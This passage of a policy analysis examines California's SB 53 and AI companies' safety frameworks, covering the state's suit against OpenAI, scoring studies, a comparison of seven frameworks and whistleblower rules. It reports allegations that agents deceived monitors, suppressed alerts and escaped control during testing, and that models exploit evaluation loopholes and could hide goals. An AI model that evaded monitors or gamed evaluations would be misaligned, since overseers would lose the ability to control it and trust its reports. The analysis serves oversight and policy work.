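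Bonta also alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

The complaint also concerns what OpenAI did not disclose. By the state's account, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. California Attorney General Bonta, whose office had subpoenaed the company on September 30, alleges that it responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, the state had trouble getting the facts even with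 a subpoena, which suggests that a breach of a framework could be hard to prove.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also carried his response. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. This was a press response, not a legal defence, and it did not directly address whether the earlier assurances were true. Other developers having the same problem would not make it accurate to say that OpenAI had solved it.

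### Why the state may have preferred older laws

The older laws allow remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the alleged nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly, and surrender any resulting profits.

The older laws also suit the facts better. To use SB 53's ban on false statements, the state would have to connect each statement to catastrophic risk as the act defines it and address the good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the statement need not concern catastrophic risk.

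The fines are smaller per violation, at up to $2,500 for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total at most $400,000, less than SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. If it counted a violation for every customer misled by a statement, the total could reach billions. Surrendering profits could also cost OpenAI far more than any fine under SB 53.

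Like California, Alabama has turned to general law. In August it opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Laws like these apply whether or not a company has written a framework, so a company cannot avoid them by writing a vague one.

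### Why a careful company might promise less

Under SB 53, by contrast, vague commitments help the company that makes them. Gallagher describes two cases that show the difference. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. SB 53 was not yet law. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the two numbers.

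Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. The increase looks "material", but Google's wording sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether it is.

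A small model shows how this affects what a company writes. Suppose a company is choosing between "we will run this test before every release" and "we will test as appropriate". The specific promise brings some benefit *v*, such as the trust of customers or regulators. It also carries a risk. Let *p* be the chance that the company breaks the promise, *q* the chance that somebody detects the breach, *F* the fine and *R* the loss of reputation. The specific promise is worth making only if

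*v* > *p* × *q* × (*F* + *R*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a 20% chance of breaking a specific promise and a 50% chance of being caught if it does, and that being caught would bring a $1 million fine and a $20 million reputational loss. The expected cost of the promise is 0.2 × 0.5 × $21 million, or $2.1 million, of which the fine accounts for only $100,000. Suppose also that the promise is worth $2.5 million to the company and, for simplicity, that the hedged commitment costs nothing because nobody can prove that the company broke it.

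| Fine | Reputational loss | Expected cost of the specific promise | What the company writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | $0.6 million | Specific promise |
| $1 million | $20 million | $2.1 million | Specific promise |
| $3 million | $20 million | $2.3 million | Specific promise |
| $10 million | $20 million | $3.0 million | Hedged commitment |
| $1 million | $40 million | $4.1 million | Hedged commitment |

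Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million makes this company withdraw its promise. The state then collects no fines, and the public learns less about what the company does. Bad publicity has the same effect, so a watchdog that harshly punishes broken promises but ignores empty ones can also encourage companies to hedge.

Higher fines do have a good effect on companies that can't hedge their promises. Suppose the company could spend $2 million on better procedures and cut its chance of breaking the promise from 20% to 5%. With a $1 million fine, the spending would reduce its expected losses by about $1.6 million, so it would not be worthwhile. With a $10 million fine, the spending would reduce them by $2.25 million, so a company that had to make the promise would spend the money. But its total expected cost would be $2.75 million, more than the $2.5 million that the promise is worth.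 If the law let the company write "as appropriate" instead, it would do that and skip the spending.

Better detection has the same effect. If an auditor raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, with the fine at $1 million, the expected cost would rise to about $3.8 million and the company would again choose the hedged wording. Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document is easy to satisfy. Audits and large fines are much more useful when the law also requires the company to make specific promises.

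The model leaves out a third option, in which a company keeps the specific promise but decides that the circumstances that trigger it never arose. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher recounts. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI arguably did the opposite with GPT-5.3-Codex. It applied the High label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that threshold, and the Midas Project's case depends on that label. A company's lawyers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it should avoid precautionary labels.

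### What pushes companies to be specific

SB 53 limits hedging somewhat by requiring frameworks to cover certain topics. A large frontier developer must include capability thresholds, and once it has published a threshold, outsiders can ask whether a model has reached it. The dispute over Critical was possible only because OpenAI had written that threshold down. But SB 53 does not require thresholds to be measurable, so the strength of this limit depends on how much the company chooses to say.

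Regulators outside California can ask for more. New York requires frameworks to describe each topic "in detail", and its new office could define that phrase through its rule-making power. The EU's AI Office can demand the full framework and question the company about it. In the model, these powers make the hedged version less attractive or unavailable. A company that has already worked out a precise threshold for the EU would also find it harder to claim that it had nothing precise to publish in California.

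The duty to publish reasons for any material change may also discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, since a company could lose some trust by publishing an embarrassing reason. OpenAI repeats the duty in its Frontier Governance Framework and says that two of its boards or their committees will oversee material updates. The note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card shows how a company could avoid giving a reason. By presenting the change as a clarification of what it had always meant, OpenAI could argue that it had not modified anything.

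Customers and courts may also treat vague wording as a warning sign. If it lost the company in the example $1 million in business, the company would prefer the specific promise even with the $10 million fine, and would pay for the better procedures needed to keep it. A bank choosing an AI supplier might well ask why one developer names its tests and another does not, but there is little evidence so far that buyers do this.

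The courts may matter sooner. California's suit targets OpenAI's broad reassurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes, so the state does not need to show that OpenAI broke a numbered commitment in a framework. If the state wins, a company that promises constant oversight in blog posts and executives' statements would have to provide it or stop promising it, and could no longer rely on a cautious legal document.

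## How specific are the frameworks that companies have published?

Most published frameworks list the dangers a company tests for but don't specify exactly which result would make it add a safeguard or stop. In the most detailed study of these documents, the best framework scored 34% and the median one 18%. The study covered voluntary policies written before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to satisfy the law, which appear to contain fewer firm promises than their voluntary policies.

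### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one at the Seoul summit. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, which gave them 780 scores, and published a reason and supporting quotations for each. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

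- risk identification, or which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks a model could cause them;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and which thresholds warn that a model is approaching that limit;
- risk treatment, or which safeguards it uses and how it knows they work;
- risk governance, or who decides, who can object and who checks.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered it in a structured way but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. The researchers gave lower marks for "we may" than for "we will".

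One criterion is whether a company will pause development when it can't achieve the safeguards a dangerous model needs. For full marks, the company must commit to pausing, and explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Amazon wrote that once a model reached one of its thresholds, "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". Amazon repeats this firm promise in several places. But it did not promise to halt development, and the scorers could not tell whether "deploy" included use inside the company, so they gave Amazon 25%.

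This criterion makes up 3.25% of the total, so Amazon's 25% added about 0.8 percentage points to its overall score. A mark of 50%, the highest any company received, would have added only another 0.8.

The same criterion shows how much judgement the scoring involved. xAI received 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", wording the researchers themselves called heavily hedged. xAI's sentence covers a more drastic step than Amazon's, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell if xAI had broken its commitment, whereas an outsider could tell if Amazon had.

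### What the scores show

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion.

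| | Median | Highest-scoring company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors that AI companies could copy, but few had. Only G42 described a management committee dedicated to risk, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit of their AI risk management.

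The top score for risk analysis was lower than for any other area, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability of a given amount of harm. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, typically because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework was a partial exception. Its threshold for AI that improves itself was a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a proper numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model.

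On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Perhaps the leaders could learn from these companies. But a company whose models are far from dangerous can also easily promise a great deal, because it won't have to act on the promise soon.

### Discretion and competitors

Companies hedged most about the most important decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they wrote about pausing development. Executives usually kept the final say. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its leadership was responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

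Several companies also tied their standards to those of their competitors. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, but that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If two companies released models that could each help with the same cyberattack, Meta's wording, read literally, would cover neither model, because neither would be unique.

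One argument for such clauses is that a company can do little good by withholding a dangerous ability that is already widely available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to relax theirs.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both new versions were less precise. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may". It replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify", and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

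Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold for AI research as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, used "historical rates" as the comparison instead. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to weigh the extra risk from its models against the risk from its competitors' models. However, the new version was the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four risk areas the researchers looked for, including harmful manipulation.

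Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or was retreating.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good, so a company could score well even if it set its thresholds far too high. They also assessed only the written documents, so a company that does more than it writes would score too low, and one that ignores its own framework would score too high.

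The researchers called their standard "aspirational". They took it from an earlier paper, which three of them co-wrote, that adapts practices from industries with decades of experience. So a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what is needed. The rankings in the middle are also uncertain. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but on another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch covered more than frameworks, which explains some of the difference.

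The main limitation for judging SB 53 is the researchers' choice of documents. Anthropic had published a framework specifically for the law by the time they finished, but they scored its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it was "more comprehensive".

### The documents written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's law. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework sorts models into tiers for these risks and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards. As Gallagher noted, the tiers lack binding safeguards. An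 outsider can therefore learn how Anthropic would classify a dangerous model, but not what Anthropic must then do.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. Whether an outsider could hold a company to such a document depends on whether it sets a measurable capability threshold, names a safeguard, states the consequence if that safeguard is missing, and names a decision-maker.

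OpenAI sets three threshold tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a strength because the baseline does not rise as competitors release better models. But OpenAI does not say how much help is "meaningful", or which test measures it. It describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" but publishes no measurements for them.

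OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it. The EU's Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, and they may appear in the confidential version of the framework that OpenAI gives to the AI Office.

OpenAI names few safeguards except in cybersecurity. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored "as appropriate", but doesn't assign any particular mitigation to a tier. To protect model weights, it lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, detailed logging and approval by more than one person. These are standard computer security measures, and anyone with access to the company's systems could check them.

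OpenAI's framework is firmer about consequences. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce it enough. But OpenAI never defines an acceptable level, so the company decides when its own rule applies. The framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

OpenAI names the corporate entities responsible for compliance in the United States and the EU, and an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations. It writes that a model "may be approved" without saying who approves it, and refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail.

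OpenAI's framework is most specific where a law or code is also specific. OpenAI says it will publish changes to the framework within 30 days, review it every 12 months and consider updating its reports on its most capable models every six months. Its definition of severe harm includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. All of these numbers come from SB 53 or the Code. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and on this point OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This suggests that legislators who want more specific frameworks would have to set more specific requirements.

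### Seven companies side by side

The table compares OpenAI's legal document with six frameworks from 2025. The Anthropic entry is its voluntary policy, which was in force when SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks, so their entries show earlier versions that may differ from what binds them now.

| Framework | Capability threshold | Safeguard | If the safeguard is missing | Who decides |
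|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | Tiers described in words, such as "meaningful" help to novices | "Appropriate" measures; specific on security | Model "is not deployed" if risk is above acceptable levels | Adviser named, approver not |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy, May 2025 | Mostly described in words | Detailed for its lower safety level; mainly outcomes for the next | Pause training of more capable models, with an exception linked to competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
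| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Published security levels; other measures it "may include" | No clear commitment to halt | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, 2025 | Scenarios, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network | Reduce risk to "moderate levels" | Stop development, if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat | A leadership team |
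| xAI, August 2025 | Must not lie more than 50% of the time on an honesty test | Filters and safety training, in general terms | "May temporarily fully shut down" the system | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Mostly without numbers | Security measures linked to capability levels | Only a partial commitment to halt | Designated senior executives |
| Amazon, 2025 | Mostly without numbers | Named encryption standards; other measures not linked to thresholds | "Will not deploy" | Senior leadership |

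None of the seven frameworks is firm on all four points. Amazon's comes close on the consequence but defines the threshold loosely, while xAI's gives a number that anyone can check but has a weak consequence. If any part of a promise is vague, the whole promise is hard to enforce. For example, a company can comply with "we will not deploy" by deciding that its model never reached a loosely defined threshold.

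Companies were exact mainly about security. Amazon described its measures against model theft in nearly three pages, and Stelling and colleagues gave them 74%, the highest score in that category. No company scored above 40% for its safeguards against misuse.

### Why two companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained why they keep a voluntary policy separate from their legal framework. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) similarly called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and described the legal document as applying the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations".

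SB 53 and companies' voluntary policies don't always cover the same harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's thresholds are far lower, so the document it requires has to cover less severe harms as well. OpenAI also noted that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold, so it can apply to a model that the law doesn't cover.

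But different definitions don't explain why OpenAI's legal document omits its promise to halt development at the highest level, because OpenAI could have adjusted the definitions and kept the promise. Neither company mentions legal liability as a reason, although it is harder for California to fine a company for breaking a promise that isn't in its legal framework. OpenAI's legal department also oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and lawyers tend to be careful about what a company promises.

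### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's repeated revisions to its voluntary policy show how a framework can become weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The company keeps a public log of the changes, with marked-up copies of most of the recent versions (Anthropic, 2026).

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. In May, the month it first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed what those safeguards had to withstand. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders working without a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the standard no longer required protection against a skilled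 employee who set out to steal the model.

The largest change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The company committed instead to publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section on outside review of the Risk Reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

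The new policy is clearly weaker as a rule for stopping dangerous projects. It may be more informative, since the old policy did not require a public estimate of risk across all models. Some of the roadmap goals are also easy to check. By April, Anthropic could report that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal review of how changes to its data retention might improve its safeguards. But these are goals for completing work, and a company can meet them while its models become more dangerous.

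Later changes were smaller. Readers had pointed out that the new threshold for AI research was ambiguous. Anthropic had written about AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or just doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the speed of improvement. This threshold is more precise but probably also harder to reach, because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers.

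At the end of April, version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board that oversees some of its decisions. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewer needs the Trust's approval. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version 3.4.

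When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it openly dropped the pause commitment and published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrasted favourably with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But the pause commitment was in the document that Anthropic had said would remain voluntary.

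### Grades since the law took effect

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer assessment that uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on six subjects. One subject was safety frameworks, which the experts judged under nearly the same four headings as SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight of the companies six months earlier.

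| Company | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The grades moved very little. Each grade averages scores from experts who chose their own weights, so a one-step change may not mean much. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

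The Future of Life Institute's recommendations are more useful than its letter grades. It urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

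Anthropic's grade rose in the same months that it dropped its pause commitment. The institute credited it with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but urged it to restore the pause commitment. A company can therefore get a high grade for writing more, even if it weakens its most important commitment.

Mistral's F grade shows how little the EU Code requires companies to publish. Mistral signed the Code and had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, but the institute still recommended that it publish a full one.

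### The defence of flexible wording

Companies have a serious argument for vagueness, because the science is unsettled and a rigid promise may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic has urged legislators not to "lock in specific technical approaches" that may not make sense later. The first version of its own policy, for example, required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it broke that rule by finishing one round three days late. Its staff had wanted more time to draw out everything the model could do, and the delay improved the tests. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

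Thresholds can also become harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

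Test results may be misleading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company that promised to release any model scoring below a fixed mark might therefore release a dangerous one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that observing a model's behaviour cannot prove it has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals such a goal during testing behaves exactly like a model without one.

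Companies may also keep their published frameworks vague because the details could help someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of particular abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards and shared it only with selected organisations, such as government AI safety institutes. A company's internal criteria may therefore be more specific than its published framework suggests.

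These arguments are strongest for loss of control, because it would be unreasonable to demand a precise promise about something nobody can yet measure. The frameworks are also weakest on this risk. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 6% for measures to show that a model will not act against its developer. The arguments are weaker for other risks. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. A company could name such a test and the score that would trigger safeguards, and treat a low score with caution.

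Companies can also be specific about who is in charge without any advance in AI science. They can name the person who can stop a release and say whether an auditor will check the decision. Yet the median score for governance was only 20%.

A specific framework can still be flexible, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic could find, disclose and fix its three-day testing delay in 2024 because its policy gave a numerical testing interval. If the policy had required testing "at appropriate intervals", nobody would have known about the delay.

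## Have the laws changed what developers do, and who can check?

Developers have published more since California passed SB 53, and some of the new documents exist because of the law. It is much harder to show that the law has made companies promise more or do more safety work. Outsiders have few ways to check, because California does not routinely inspect developers. They rely mostly on employees who speak up and evaluators the companies choose to let in.

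### Publishing, promising and doing

A researcher can show that a company publishes more by finding a document or kind of information that it used to keep private. To show that the company promises more, the researcher would need to find a commitment in its legal documents that its earlier voluntary policies lacked. To show that it does more, they would need evidence of conduct, such as an added test, a delayed release or an expanded safety team, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

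Even if developers did change their practices after a law took effect, the law may not have caused the change. Ideally, a researcher would compare developers that the law covers with similar developers that it doesn't. But SB 53 took effect for the leading American developers on the same day, and most of them were also preparing for the EU's rules at the time. Smaller developers make a poor comparison because their models are less dangerous and attract less attention.

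### What changed around the deadlines

The clearest examples of new documents are the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with the new rules, though both companies had already published voluntary ones.

Outsiders could not be sure which companies had to publish a safety framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026, although Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law. This discrepancy probably arises because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used for training, and SB 53 doesn't require them to.

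SB 53 does not seem to have made transparency reports uniform. *GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, found that OpenAI's system card for that model lacked many things that Anthropic includes in its cards. Both companies were subject to SB 53 by then, so the extra material reflects Anthropic's own choices more than the legal minimum. It would be easy to measure whether system cards have become more punctual by comparing their dates with model release dates before and after January 2026.

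Companies have also said more about how they use models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and had made staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI said that researchers had used its Codex tool to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of internal use, so it doesn't explain why the companies made these statements publicly. Marketing might explain it, since saying that a model quadruples productivity also promotes the model.

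There is little sign that companies now promise more. The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with the law appear to contain fewer firm commitments than their voluntary policies, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law may not have caused Anthropic to drop the promise, since competition is at least as plausible a reason.

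The best evidence that companies do more concerns outside testing, but much of it predates the law. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and two other groups had tested its o3 model, including early versions. METR published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk that October, and OpenAI published *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) in November. Companies may have been preparing for SB 53 by the autumn, because Newsom had signed it in September, but that can't explain the o3 tests, which OpenAI had reported by July.

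Some of this outside work has had practical results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. SB 53 required neither of these changes in what Anthropic knows or says, though the first probably made its systems safer.

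The incidents of 2026 are a strong alternative to the laws as an explanation for what developers did next. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff much deeper access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links this decision to a pledge the company made in September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and to a White House accord in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In August, also shortly after the break-in, OpenAI decided to pause some work on its Astra model. That decision followed a promise in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

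New safety roles would be good evidence of change if a company had created them because of the law and given them real power, such as the right to stop a release. OpenAI's framework for complying with the law relies on its Safety Advisory Group, which already had a role under the voluntary framework. SB 53 requires large developers to set up one new process, an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, but outsiders can't easily see whether anybody uses it.

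None of these comparisons is a causal study. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded companies without trying to isolate the effect of any law. Charnock and colleagues argue that transparency improves safety practices, but their evidence includes a 2005 finding that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. Their more direct examples, including METR's three-week test, involve experts who got inside access, and don't show that publishing a document has the same effect.

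### What the state can demand

Cal OES receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, but SB 53 gives it no general power to demand the tests behind them. According to LawAI, it also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger if no law has been broken. California says its subpoena to OpenAI produced little.

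The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 more generously, as a law that lets government bodies verify what companies claim. That description fits the law's purpose better than its text, and the report also urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the agency is gaining some expertise. But companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group whose ideas shaped SB 53, now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

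A more basic problem with the summaries on internal use is that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies in any detail what they should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of contents, which covers models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can also use them. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that was helping to train its successor.

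Their questions fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks it does, whether it works without human direction for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
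- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to get the model to fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and what it will do if the model behaves badly.

Several of these questions require numerical answers, which would be harder to hedge. Officials could also track a figure, such as the share of changes that humans review, from quarter to quarter.

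Companies have reasons to keep such details private. A rival could learn that a large new model was coming, and a hacker, or a model trying to evade control, could learn how the monitoring works. News that one company was devoting far more computing power to automated research might also push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only high-level summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest reporting test scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major update, which would fit SB 53's quarterly schedule.

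California has no obvious way to impose the list, but New York's new office could probably adopt parts of it. Officials would still need a way to verify the companies' figures.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know about violations. California's general labour law already protected employees who report a violation of law to the government or to a manager, and SB 53 created new violations to report. An engineer who reasonably believes that her company skipped a test in its framework, misled the public about it or failed to report a critical safety incident can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate.

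SB 53 also protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. This protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

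Suppose a company finds that an unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon and keeps using it internally, without breaking any law or its own framework. A researcher on the safety team could probably report this safely, but a sales manager who learned the same facts probably could not. A contractor who had carried out the tests could not either, because California's protections cover only employees.

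San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* blames late concessions for gaps in the law's whistleblower protections. Dropping contractors from those protections matters because, as LawAI points out, developers often hire contractors to attack their models and test their safety. Outside evaluation firms get no protection from retaliation either.

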